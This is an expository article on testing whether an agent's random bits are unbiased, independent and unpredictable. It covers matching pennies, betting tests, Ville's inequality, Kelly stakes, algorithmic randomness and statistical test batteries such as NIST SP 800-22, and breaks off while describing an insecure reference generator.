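# Testing whether an agent's random bits are fair and unpredictable, and why mechanisms should not depend on it

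## What is claimed when an agent says its bits are random?

A random bit is a 0 or a 1 produced by a chance process such as a coin toss. People and machines use random bits when nobody should be able to foresee a choice, such as in games, encryption, drawing lots and deciding whom to inspect. The agent making the choices, whether a person, an institution or a program, often also claims in effect that each bit is an independent toss of a fair coin. A predictor, meaning a person or program that states a forecast or a bet on each bit before seeing it, can refute that claim by being right too often. The bits alone cannot confirm it, because someone may know a random-looking string in advance. The word "random" combines several claims here, which the simple game of matching pennies helps to distinguish.

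### Matching pennies

Alice and Bob each hold a penny. In every round both show heads or tails at the same moment. If the sides match, Alice wins Bob's penny; if they differ, Bob wins hers. With heads written as 0 and tails as 1, the notation of Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, Alice's winnings are:

| | Bob shows 0 | Bob shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice shows 0** | +1 | −1 |
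| **Alice shows 1** | −1 | +1 |

Bob's winnings are the same numbers with the signs reversed, which makes the game zero-sum.

Suppose Alice shows 1 with probability p. If Bob shows 0, he wins a penny whenever she shows 1 and loses one whenever she shows 0, so he can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If he shows 1, he can expect 1 − 2p. These amounts are negatives of each other, so unless p = ½, one of them is positive and Bob can choose it. If p = 0.6, for example, he can show 0 every time and win an average of a fifth of a penny per round. If p = ½, both amounts are zero, so Alice's expected loss is zero whatever Bob does. This holds even if he knows that she is tossing a fair coin, provided he does not know how the coin has landed.

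The same reasoning leads Bob to the same rule. A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities, and a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. The only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to choose by tossing a fair coin.

Each player needs a fresh toss every round, so each needs n random bits for n rounds. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has only (1 − γ)n random bits, the opponent can win at least γ pennies per round on average. With 90 tosses for 100 rounds, Bob should expect to lose at least ten pennies to Alice if she knows his rule but not his tosses.

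Her method is to list every sequence of moves that Bob's tosses could produce. In each round she bets on the move that most of the remaining sequences make, then strikes out the sequences that Bob's actual move rules out. A close vote wins her little but roughly halves the list; a lopsided vote wins her almost a full penny. Budinich and Fortnow show that her expected winnings and the expected number of halvings always add up to at least one per round. A list of 2⁹⁰ sequences allows only 90 halvings, so over 100 rounds the other ten have to come in pennies. (Going through such a list takes far more computing time than any real opponent has, which will matter for pseudorandom generators.)

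*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) proves that in every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium calls for randomness, including matching pennies, the number of random bits must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It also shows that in some games outside the zero-sum class, a fixed supply lasts for any number of rounds. Every player in those games has something to lose if cooperation breaks down, so the threat of punishment can replace random bits. Zero-sum games allow no such threat because one player's loss is always the other's gain.

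### Three claims in one word

*Randomness?* (Landsman, 2019), a review of how philosophers and physicists have used the term "random", argues that it always takes its meaning from some opposite, which changes with the use. For an agent's bits, the relevant opposites are bias, dependence and foreknowledge. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards body NIST, defines an ideal source as one whose every bit is unbiased, independent of the other bits, and unpredictable.

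Bits are unbiased if each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. A coin that lands tails with probability three quarters is biased and, with tails written as 1, might produce 1101111010110111. Its tosses are still independent, since no toss affects another.

Independence means that knowing the other bits doesn't help predict this one. Suppose a fair coin chooses the first bit and the rest alternate, as in 0101010101010101. Every position is 0 or 1 with probability one half, yet each bit determines the next. Physical devices can have a milder form of this fault. Stipčević (2023), in *Randomness*, considers a generator in which a beamsplitter, a kind of half-silvered mirror, sends each photon to one of two detectors, and each detector cannot register another photon for 40 nanoseconds after a hit. With photons arriving every 1,000 nanoseconds on average, a bit repeats its predecessor about 48%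 of the time instead of 50%, although zeros and ones remain equally common.

Bits are unpredictable to an observer if the observer cannot use what it knows to predict them with a probability of success above one half. Suppose Bob tosses a fair coin sixteen times on the evening before the game, writes down 0110001011101001, and plays the list in order. Alice has seen the list, so she wins every round, even though nothing is wrong with the coin or the string. The same bits protect Bob completely against Carol, who has not seen the list. A hidden channel is any unnoticed route by which information about the bits reaches a participant who is assumed to lack it, and Alice's look at the list is a simple example.

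Bias and dependence are properties of the process that makes the bits, so in principle one could establish them by studying that process alone. Unpredictability depends on what a particular observer knows, so the same string can be unpredictable to one observer and predictable to another. Unpredictability is also more demanding, because anyone who knows how the process works can use a bias or a dependence to guess the bits better than chance. Bits that such an observer cannot predict must therefore be unbiased, independent and secret. Here, "fair random bits" means bits that are unbiased and independent, whether or not anyone knows them.

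Definitions of randomness do not always include secrecy. Stipčević defines a random bit generator as a device whose bits have an expected value of one half and carry no information about the bits before them. A device could meet this definition while a second wire delivered every bit to an opponent. Cryptographers have to rule out this leak. Barker and colleagues reserve the term "fresh randomness" for output that nobody has used before or made available outside. McKay (2026), in *Getting Randomness Right*, a guide to the same NIST standards, adds that whoever runs a deterministic generator must keep secret its internal state and its seed, the short input from which the generator computes everything else.

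### Advantage and entropy

A predictor's advantage is the amount by which its success rate exceeds one half. In matching pennies, a player who guesses right with probability ½ + a wins, on average, (½ + a) − (½ − a) = 2a pennies per round. Against the photon device above, a predictor who always bets on a change is right 52% of the time, an advantage of 0.02, which is worth four pennies per hundred rounds. A gambler betting on the bits at fair odds could likewise build a fortune from any lasting advantage. Betting tests use this idea to refute false claims of randomness.

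Cryptographers use the same scale for a related task. *Discussion on the Full Entropy Assumption of the SP 800-90 Series* (Buller, Kaufer and colleagues, 2023) defines a game in which an adversary receives a large batch of outputs and has to say whether they came from a real generator or an ideal one, each being equally likely. The generator is good enough if even an adversary with unlimited computing power cannot be right with probability above ½ + δ. For the NIST standards, the paper sets δ = 2⁻¹⁰, which limits the adversary's success rate to about 0.501.

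Advantage describes guesses at one bit at a time. For guesses at a whole string, the usual measure is min-entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely string. If a source has min-entropy m, the best single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The more familiar Shannon entropy is the average of minus the base-2 logarithm of each outcome's probability, weighted by that probability. *On the Key-Uncertainty of Quantum Ciphers*, by Damgård, Pedersen and Salvail, illustrates the difference with two small distributions. One has two outcomes with probabilities ½ and ½, and the other has three with ½, ¼ and ¼. Their Shannon entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits, but both have a min-entropy of 1 because the best single guess is right half the time in either case. Min-entropy is the safer measure of how well a string protects its owner, because an opponent who needs to be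 right only once cares about the best guess rather than the average.

The sixteen-bit examples have very different min-entropies. The coin that lands tails three times in four has a min-entropy of about 6.6 bits, because the best guess, sixteen ones, succeeds one time in a hundred. The alternating string with a fair first bit has a min-entropy of 1 bit. Bob's written list has 16 bits for Carol and none for Alice. As Barker and colleagues point out, entropy belongs to a probability distribution, not to a particular string, and the relevant distribution is the one conditioned on what the guesser knows.

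### Who has a reason to toss the coin?

At the equilibrium of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin. While Alice does so, Bob's expected payoff is zero whether he plays heads, tails, or any sequence of the two, so the payoffs give him no reason to toss his coin. More generally, *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) explains that a player in a mixed-strategy equilibrium must be indifferent among all the actions the strategy mixes, since otherwise the player would drop the worse ones.

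Pavlovic and colleagues consider a case in which Bob plays 01 twenty times. A fair coin produces that string with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, the same as any irregular-looking string of forty bits. If Alice reasons only from the probabilities of a fair coin, she has no grounds for suspicion and goes on tossing. Bob knows this, so he may as well play the alternating string, or forty zeros. But Alice can reason about Bob in the same way, so both may stop tossing. Their expected payoffs stay the same, because neither is more likely than the other to come out ahead, but the spread of outcomes changes. When two fixed patterns are played against each other, one player will almost surely keep winning.

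Bob has a reason to toss his coin if Alice looks for patterns, because once she finds one she can take his pennies. If she counts zeros and ones, she will catch a string of zeros but miss the alternating string. Counting pairs catches that one too. There is always another pattern to look for, such as tossing in the even rounds and alternating in the odd ones. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the players stay at the equilibrium only as long as each one's play passes the other's tests.

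Bob's incentive to toss a fair coin depends on how well Alice can work out his strategy from his moves. If he alternates while she tosses, the two are not at an equilibrium, because she could gain by matching him, whereas a fair coin would leave her nothing to gain. This reasoning is correct, but the definition of equilibrium assumes that Alice knows Bob's strategy. An actual opponent sees only his moves and has to infer the rule behind them.

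The incentive is weaker still if randomising takes effort. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, deduct the effort of computation, including randomising, from a player's payoff. If every action has the same expected payoff before that deduction, a player strictly prefers not to randomise. The game may then have no equilibrium. Hubáček and colleagues cite rock-paper-scissors as their example. If neither player randomises, whoever is doing worse can always switch to a winning move. Halpern and Pass think it realistic to assume that randomising takes effort, given how much difficulty people have in simulating chance.

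This also applies to mechanisms, which are sets of rules meant to produce a certain result given how the participants will act. Many common mechanisms use random bits. A tax authority picks some returns for audit at random so that nobody can tell whether it is safe to cheat, and a lottery draws a number at random so that every ticket has the same chance of winning. These two uses depend on different claims about the bits. A biased lottery draw is unfair to people holding the less likely numbers, even if nobody could predict the result. An audit schedule that selects every taxpayer equally often is unbiased, but it deters nobody if taxpayers can read it before they file. Timing also matters. Everyone can know the winning lottery number after the draw, but the lottery is spoiled if even one person knows it while tickets are still on sale.

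The official who selects the returns is in Bob's position. Taking the files in alphabetical order is less work than drawing lots, and it deters taxpayers equally well as long as they believe the selection is random. The official's pattern may also be less likely to be exposed than Bob's. Alice exposes Bob's pattern by winning his pennies in front of him, while a taxpayer who has worked out the order of the files can underreport in years when he expects not to be selected, and has good reason to keep quiet.

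## How can a predictor refute the claim?

Suppose Alice is twelve pennies ahead of Bob after a hundred rounds of matching pennies. She may have found a pattern in his play, or she may have been lucky, since someone guessing fair tosses gets at least that far ahead about one time in seven. To refute Bob's claim that his bits are fair and that she cannot predict them, she needs a way of betting that rarely produces large winnings by luck alone, and she needs to know how rarely. Statisticians call this method testing by betting.

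### Betting with a fixed capital

Alice starts with a capital of 1. Before seeing each bit, she guesses its value and stakes a fraction f of her current capital on the guess at even odds. A correct guess multiplies her capital by 1 + f and a wrong one by 1 − f. She can stake any fraction f from 0 to 1 but cannot borrow, so her capital never falls below zero. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, call bets "predictable" if they depend only on earlier observations.

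Cook and Flaherty (2024), in *Hedging in Sequential Experiments*, consider a coin that may land on one side three times in four. A gambler stakes half her capital on that side every time, so each toss multiplies her capital by 3/2 or 1/2. Suppose Alice bets this way on 1 for each bit of the string 1101111010110111, which the biased coin of the previous section produced. The first two bits raise her capital from 1 to 2.25, and the 0 that follows reduces it to 1.125. After sixteen bits she has won twelve bets and lost four, so her capital is (3/2)¹² × (1/2)⁴, or about 8.1.

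If the bits are fair and Alice cannot foresee them, she is right half the time whatever she picks. Her average capital after the next bit is ½(1 + f) + ½(1 − f) = 1 times her current capital, whatever fraction f of it she stakes. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Alice's capital is a test martingale because it also starts at 1 and never becomes negative.

### Ville's inequality

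The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if the bits are fair and Alice cannot foresee them, the probability that her capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. Her capital would therefore reach 8.1 with a probability of at most 1/8.1, or about 12%, and 1,000 with a probability of at most 0.1%.

To prove this, suppose Alice stops betting once her capital reaches 1/α. Stopping means staking nothing from then on, so her expected capital after n bits is still 1. Her capital is never negative, and it is at least 1/α if she has reached the target by that point. Her expected capital is therefore at least 1/α times the probability that she has reached the target. Since it equals 1, that probability cannot exceed α. This holds for every n, so the probability that she ever reaches the target is also at most α.

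The ban on borrowing is essential because a gambler with unlimited credit who doubles the stake after every loss is practically certain to end up one penny ahead, even against a fair coin. Gamblers called this scheme a "martingale" for centuries before mathematicians took over the word (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009, *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*). Without credit, the bound is close to exact. If Alice stakes everything on every bit, she reaches 1,024 against a fair coin with a probability of exactly 1 in 1,024. With smaller stakes, she tends to overshoot her target a little, which makes the true probability slightly lower than α.

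Because the inequality covers the whole game, Alice may look at her capital after every bit and stop whenever she likes. A conventional significance test does not allow this, because it fixes the number of bits in advance, counts the correct guesses and calculates the probability of doing at least as well against a fair coin. If Alice repeats such a test after every bit and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5 percent level, she will eventually get one even if the coin is fair. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about this habit back to 1940, when the mathematician William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. It also cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56 percent of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding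 whether to collect more data.

The proof assumes only that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given everything Alice knows when she bets. If she reaches 1,000, either this assumption is false or an event with a probability of at most one in a thousand has occurred. This does not mean that the chance Bob is honest is one in a thousand, because that chance also depends on how much she trusted him beforehand. Alice cannot tell from her winnings alone which part of the assumption failed. Bob made his list with a fair coin the evening before, but if Alice had seen it, she could have staked everything on each bit and held 1,024 after ten bits.

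### The best stake

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that delivers the results of baseball games before the betting closes. If the wire is perfect, the gambler stakes everything and doubles his money with each game. Kelly asked what he should do if the wire is sometimes wrong. The same arithmetic applies to a predictor who relies on a pattern in the bits instead of a private wire.

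Let each forecast be right with probability p, and let the gambler stake the same fraction f every time. After W correct and L wrong forecasts, his capital is (1 + f)ᵂ(1 − f)ᴸ. The base-2 logarithm of the capital counts how many times it has doubled. In the long run a fraction p of the forecasts are right, so the number of doublings per bit approaches

G(f) = p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f).

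This is largest where its slope is zero, which means p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), or **f = 2p − 1**. The best stake is therefore twice the predictor's advantage. It makes 1 + f equal to 2p and 1 − f equal to 2(1 − p), so that

G = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = **1 − H(p)**,

where H(p) is the Shannon entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands on one side with probability p. A fair coin has H = 1 and allows no growth. Kelly pointed out that 1 − H(p) is also the rate at which a wire with this error rate transmits information, so the speed at which the gambler gets rich measures how much the wire reveals.

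The gambler maximises doublings rather than expected capital because expected capital is largest if he stakes everything every time, and then one wrong forecast leaves him broke. Once broke, he can gather no more evidence, however good his later forecasts. With p = 0.75 and 53 bits, his expected capital would be about two billion, but all of that comes from the one chance in four million that he is never wrong.

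Refuting the claim with a thousandfold gain takes about 9.97/(1 − H(p)) bits, because a thousandfold gain is about 9.97 doublings and the growth rate is 1 − H(p) doublings per bit.

| Forecasts right | Best stake | Doublings per bit | Bits for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | all | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.531 | 19 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.189 | 53 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.0290 | 343 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.00115 | 8,600 |
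| 51% | 0.02 | 0.000289 | 34,500 |

For a small advantage a, the growth rate is roughly 2.9a², so halving the advantage quadruples the number of bits needed. A predictor can be right 52 percent of the time against the photon device of the previous section, and would need about 8,600 bits to refute the claim. At a million photons a second, the device produces that many in under a hundredth of a second. A taxpayer predicting one audit decision a year with the same advantage would need about 8,600 years.

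The figures in the table are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. In the rows from 75 percent down, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about half the average. An unlucky start can add a long delay. After three losses in a row, Cook and Flaherty's gambler holds one eighth of her starting capital and needs about sixteen more bits to get back to where she began. No other method would do much better on average, though. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves lower bounds on how long a test takes if it limits false alarms to α and is certain to detect a real fault eventually. These bounds are inversely proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the true probabilities are from the claimed ones. For a predictor who is right with probability p, this divergence is 1 − H(p) bits, the same as Kelly's growth rate.

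Alice may not know p, and overestimating it leads her to stake too much. If she is right 60 percent of the time and stakes two fifths of her capital instead of the optimal one fifth, she slowly loses money. Staking too little is safer, since a stake of one tenth still gives her three quarters of the best growth rate. She can also estimate p from her record so far and adjust her stake, since Ville's inequality holds for any stakes chosen before the bits they concern. *The Price of Peeking* (2026), which applies betting tests to leaks from an implementation of the encryption standard ML-KEM, mentions online Newton steps, an algorithm for choosing the stakes.

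### Many predictors at once

Alice usually has many ideas about what Bob might be doing and doesn't know which is right. If she tries them all on his past bits and picks the best, she is likely to be misled by one that did well by luck. If a million people guess independently at 343 fair tosses, the best of them will probably be right about 63 percent of the time, which is higher than the expected score of a predictor that really is 60 percent accurate.

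To fix this, Alice can give each of the N predictors 1/N of her starting capital of 1 and let each bet with its own share. Her total is then the average of what the predictors would have had if each had started with 1. This total is still a test martingale, even if the predictors copy one another, so Ville's inequality still applies. If one predictor multiplies its share by M, the total is at least M/N, so pooling puts her at most log₂ N doublings behind the best predictor.

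Pooling a million predictors adds about twenty doublings to the ten needed for a thousandfold gain. A 60 percent predictor in the pool therefore needs about 1,030 bits, only about three times the 343 it needs on its own. The same factor applies at any level of skill, so a perfect predictor in the pool needs thirty bits instead of ten. Pooling also helps when p is unknown, because Alice can treat the same forecasts with different stakes as different predictors.

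The shares need not be equal, but Ramdas and colleagues stress that Alice must choose them without looking at the data. If she moved all the capital to the winner afterwards, she would be back to picking the luckiest of a million. Unequal shares allow a pool of any size, even an infinite one. She can give ½ to the first predictor, ¼ to the second, ⅛ to the third and so on, since these shares add up to 1. The tenth predictor must then double its money ten times to match the pool's starting capital, and the hundredth must double it a hundred times. Nobody could run an infinite pool, but it suggests defining a sequence as random if no predictor on the list ever gets rich by betting on it.

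### Sequences that no gambler can beat

The search for such a definition began with the mathematician Richard von Mises, who in 1919 proposed to found probability theory on individual infinite sequences, which he called collectives. The frequency of ones in a collective had to approach a limit, and it had to approach the same limit in any subsequence a gambler might select by a rule. The rule could depend on earlier bits but not on the bit being selected. The sequence 101010… fails because the rule "take every second bit" selects only zeros. Von Mises saw this requirement as a ban on gambling systems, meaning that nobody should be able to profit by choosing when to bet.

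Every sequence has some rule that happens to pick out exactly its 1s, so the ban cannot cover every conceivable rule. The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that collectives exist if the rules come from a countable set, such as all those expressible in a given formal language.

Ville found that selection rules were still too weak. A fair coin's running frequency of ones should keep crossing one half, but Bienvenu and colleagues explain that, for any countable set of rules, some collective has a frequency that approaches one half only from above. In such a sequence the ones can stay ahead of the zeros forever, by a margin that keeps growing but too slowly to affect the limiting frequency. A gambler who bets a penny on 1 every time would grow rich, since his winnings in pennies equal the margin. Ville therefore proposed that strategies that vary the stake must also fail.

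He also showed that betting can match any other test. For any set containing a fraction ε of all strings of length n, such as the strings that a statistical test rejects, some strategy multiplies the gambler's starting capital by 1/ε whenever the string belongs to the set. After each bit, the gambler's capital equals his starting capital times 1/ε times the probability that a fair coin would complete the string to one in the set. A test that wrongly rejects fair bits one time in a thousand thus corresponds to a thousandfold gain, although computing the stakes may be infeasible.

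With infinite sequences, the difficulty with selection rules returns. For every sequence there is a strategy that wins on it, namely the one that stakes everything on the correct bit each time. The solution that emerged in the 1960s and 1970s was to admit only what a computer program can produce. Landsman sets out three definitions that turned out to be equivalent:

- *No pattern.* Per Martin-Löf defined a test as a sequence of shrinking sets, generated by a program, of which the nth has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails if it belongs to all of them. If the nth set contains every sequence that starts with n zeros, for example, only the sequence of all zeros fails. A Martin-Löf random sequence passes every such test.
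- *No short description.* For some constant c, no program shorter than n − c bits prints the first n bits of the sequence, for any n.
- *No winning bet.* No strategy of a certain class makes unlimited money on the sequence. Claus-Peter Schnorr's class consists of those whose capital a program can approximate from below.

Approximation from below means that the program produces ever better lower estimates without revealing how close they are, so a gambler may be unable to work out what to stake. Admitting only strategies that a gambler can compute avoids this problem but gives a weaker definition. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Schnorr proved that some sequences defeat every computable betting strategy without being Martin-Löf random. *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2021) ranks several definitions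 by strength, with Martin-Löf's the strongest and one based on computable selection rules the weakest.

*Separating Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* (2026) proves that some sequences fail a Martin-Löf test even though no computable gambler can win without limit on them, even by choosing the order in which to read the bits. Sequences that defeat all such gamblers are called Kolmogorov–Loveland random. The idea starts from three bits that are fair except that they always contain an even number of ones. Anyone who sees all three can check the rule, but a gambler can profit from it only if he knows which three bits belong together. He then reads two of them without betting and stakes everything on the third. The proof imposes conditions of this general kind on infinitely many separate blocks of bits, so that a single test exposes the fault in hindsight but no computable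 gambler can exploit it to win without limit.

### Short descriptions and concatenated numerals

Compression also gives a test for finite strings, using a counting argument that Pavlovic and colleagues spell out. Suppose Alice fixes a method for expanding short descriptions into long strings before she sees Bob's string. A description that saves at least m bits on a string of length n is at most n − m bits long, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 such descriptions. Each expands into at most one string, so the fraction of the 2ⁿ strings that can be shortened by at least m bits is less than 2¹⁻ᵐ. If Alice's method shortens Bob's string by eleven bits, the probability that a fair coin would produce a string that compresses at least this much is less than 1 in 1,024.

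She must choose the method before she sees the string, just as she must place her bets before she sees the bits. Otherwise she could choose one that works only for that string. *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (Merhav, 2024) gives an extreme example, an encoder that represents one particular sequence by a single bit and copies out every other sequence in full.

A short description can also help Alice predict. If she notices that Bob's forty bits are "01, twenty times", she can bet that the pattern will continue. Pavlovic and colleagues describe how she can separate a regular part of his play from a random part. If he tosses a coin in the even rounds and alternates in the odd ones, she stakes everything in the odd rounds and nothing in the even ones. Her capital doubles every two bits and passes 1,000 after twenty bits.

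Their most instructive example comes from writing the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another:

0110111001011101111000…

In the long run, 0 and 1 each make up half of this sequence, each of the four pairs makes up a quarter, and every longer block is also as frequent as it would be in fair coin flips, so these long-run frequencies reveal no fault. Yet a one-line program prints the sequence, and a predictor that has the program is never wrong. If it bets everything on each bit at even odds, it multiplies its stake about a thousandfold in ten bits. If the stake is instead split equally among a million predictors, this one needs about thirty bits to bring the pool the same gain.

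The words "in the long run" conceal a good deal here. Every numeral except 0 begins with a 1, so ones are too common at the start, and the excess fades very slowly. After all the numerals of up to twenty digits, which fill about twenty million bits, 52.6 percent of the bits are still ones. A gambler who merely bets on 1 would refute the claim of fairness long before that. Merhav discusses a close relative without this flaw, which lists all strings of length 1, then all strings of length 2, and so on, including those that begin with zeros:

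0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001, …

A sequence that lists all binary strings of length one in numerical order, then all those of length two, and so on, contains equal numbers of zeros and ones each time it completes a length. A very short program can print this sequence, but no lossless encoder with finite memory, however large, can compress it in the long run. Whether anyone detects the pattern therefore depends on which predictors are in the pool.

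### When the predictor loses

If Alice bets on a fair coin as though each of her forecasts had a 0.75 chance of being right, her capital shrinks. A win and a loss together multiply it by ¾, so after 53 bits she typically has about 1/2,000 of what she started with. If each forecast were right with probability 0.75, the reciprocal of her capital would be a test martingale, and by Ville's inequality her capital would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever falling to 1/1,000 of its starting value. She can therefore conclude that her forecasts are not that good, but she can't conclude anything about anyone else's forecasts of the same bits.

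Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, describes the same imbalance in betting tests of a broader hypothesis, that observations are independent and all come from one distribution, which need not be fair. He notes that these tests automatically protect against false alarms, but their power to detect a real departure depends on how good the prediction algorithm behind the bets is. A poor algorithm will rarely lead to a fair coin being rejected, but it may also lose money on a string that a better one would predict perfectly.

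Alice cannot remove the imbalance by searching for every possible pattern. As Landsman explains, no program can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary string. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that a consistent and sound system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove that *any* particular string above a certain length lacks a shorter description, although infinitely many strings do lack one. Alice can prove that a string has a short description by running the description and comparing the output with the string, but she can almost never prove that it has none. Real predictors also have limited time, and if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, some generators defeat every efficient predictor. One predictor who reaches 1,000 is strong evidence against Bob's claim, but even if a million go broke, the next one might succeed, as might someone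 with a copy of Bob's list.

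## Why are such tests hard to run in practice?

Alice's betting test works if she happens to bet on the right pattern and the game lasts long enough. People who evaluate real generators can rarely count on either. They usually receive a file of recorded bits, run a fixed set of statistical tests on it, and have to decide how much to trust the results.

### Choosing the patterns

Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018) point out in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* that infinitely many properties characterise a random sequence, but a tester can check only finitely many. In theory, a program can print the output of any pseudorandom generator, however long the output, but under certain physical assumptions no program could do this for a suitable quantum device. They ran strings from both kinds of source through tests designed to detect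 this difference. The first few tests showed nothing significant. The last showed some differences, but Abbott and colleagues could not tell whether these came from the difference that theory predicts.

An opponent can also look for patterns that the tester's list of tests doesn't cover. *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a warning from the European standards body ETSI that AI could help attackers find patterns that a quantum generator's sensors and power supply leave in its output, though exploiting them could take considerable time and effort.

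If Alice finds a pattern by searching the bits, its success on those same bits is weak evidence that they are predictable, just as the success of the luckiest of a million guessers would be. For example, in a million tosses of a fair coin, each of the 1,024 possible blocks of ten bits appears nearly a thousand times. For the block followed by the most uneven split of ones and zeros, the next bit will typically be a one about 55 or 45 percent of the time.

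To learn whether the pattern is real, she has to test it by betting on new bits. The block comes up only once in 1,024 bits on average, so even if a 1 really follows it 55 percent of the time, she needs about 1.4 million new bits, more than she started with, for a thousandfold gain.

### One fixed bit in a thousand

Subtle faults take a lot of data to detect, because the number of bits needed grows with the inverse square of the predictor's advantage. That advantage depends on both the fault and how much information the predictor has about it.

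Suppose a fair coin decides 999 of every thousand bits and the remaining one is always 1. If Alice does not know which one is fixed, she should expect each bit to be 1 with probability 0.999 × ½ + 0.001 = 0.5005. Her advantage is 0.0005, and her best stake on each bit is a thousandth of her capital. Her capital then grows by about 2.9 × 0.0005², or 7.2 × 10⁻⁷, doublings per bit, so she needs about 14 million bits to multiply it by a thousand.

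If she knows which bit is fixed, she bets everything on that bit and nothing on the other 999. Her capital doubles once every thousand bits and passes 1,000 after 10,000 bits. The source is the same in both cases, but the test takes 1,400 times as long when she doesn't know which bit is fixed.

Partial knowledge helps nearly as much. If Alice knows only that the fixed bits come exactly a thousand places apart, she can divide her capital among a thousand predictors, one for each possible position. She then needs about ten extra doublings to make up for the split, so she needs 20,000 bits instead of 10,000. If she doesn't know the spacing, she can include every spacing up to a thousand with every starting point. That makes about half a million predictors, and 29,000 bits are enough. But if a second, hidden coin scatters the fixed bits at random, nobody without access to that coin can do better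 on average than the 14 million bits.

### When the agent can prepare

Alice also has to place each bet before she sees the bit. In a game with pennies, the rules enforce this, but with a recorded file, others have only her word that she didn't look ahead. She can prove it by handing over her prediction program before she receives the file and letting someone else feed it the bits one at a time. If she is playing against Bob live, she has to hide each forecast until he has moved, because otherwise he could play the opposite.

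Bob may know that the predictor is testing him. He can toss a coin in every round she watches and do as he likes afterwards, and her bets give no evidence about rounds on which she did not bet. Even if she never stops betting, she cannot catch a rare departure from coin tossing, because a correct forecast at most doubles her capital. If Bob fixes nine bits and tosses a coin for all the others, a predictor who knows which nine can multiply her capital by only 512 on them, short of a thousand. A tax official who draws lots honestly for every return except a friend's gives the predictor one useful bit a year, so she needs ten years to pass a thousand, which is too late if that return is the one that matters.

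Formal certification has a similar weakness. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) compares the American and German standards. Under the American standard, a company seeking a certificate for an entropy source, the part of a generator that supplies its unpredictability, itself produces the data files that an accredited laboratory then analyses.

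### What a test battery does

A test battery is a fixed collection of statistical tests for a file of bits. According to Saarinen, in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith proposed four tests in the late 1930s, and a US standard for cryptographic equipment adopted essentially the same four in 1994. The best-known battery today is SP 800-22, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators for Cryptographic Applications*, which Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) wrote for NIST.

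The suite consists of 15 tests, which users typically run on a million bits. Some count the ones, in the whole file or in blocks, or measure the lengths of unbroken runs of zeros or ones. Others count short patterns, search for regular cycles, or check whether the file can be compressed. The last few treat the bits as steps left or right and examine the resulting path.

Each test yields one or more P-values. A P-value is the probability that fair bits would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In a million fair bits, for example, the number of ones averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. A file with 501,000 ones is two standard deviations from the average and has a P-value of 0.046. A file with 501,500 ones is three standard deviations from the average and has a P-value of 0.003. At the common threshold of 0.01, the first file passes and the second fails.

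The P-value is easy to misread. ETSI's *Implementation Guidelines for Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) wrongly describe it as the probability that the bits are random, which no one can calculate from the bits alone.

Almaraz Luengo and García Villalba (2024), in *Recommendations on Statistical Randomness Test Batteries for Cryptographic Purposes*, distinguish two errors a test can make, rejecting fair bits and passing faulty ones. The tester sets the probability of a false rejection by choosing the threshold, but the probability of a false pass depends on the fault. A source that fixes one bit in a thousand at 1 produces on average 500 extra ones in a million bits, which is one standard deviation. At a threshold that rejects a fair coin 1 percent of the time, the frequency test rejects this source only about 6 percent of the time, so someone who tests one file will very likely miss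 the fault.

False rejections add up as the number of tests grows. If the 15 tests were independent and each gave one P-value, with a 1 percent chance of rejecting fair bits, a fair coin would fail at least one test in 14 percent of files. Yet ETSI passes a generator only if every P-value is above the threshold, and treats even one failure as a reason for concern. One failure is weak evidence when measured by betting gains. By Ville's result, each such test corresponds to a bet that multiplies its stake by 100 when the bits fail the test. If Alice divides her capital equally among the 15 bets, one failure guarantees her only about 6.7 times her starting capital.

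### Insecure generators that pass

An appendix to SP 800-22 describes several generators for reference. In 2022 Saarinen examined them and concluded that none is secure, although many pass the tests.

One of them starts from a secret 512-bit number. To make the next block of output, it cubes the current number and keeps the last 512 binary digits:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ³ mod 2⁵¹².

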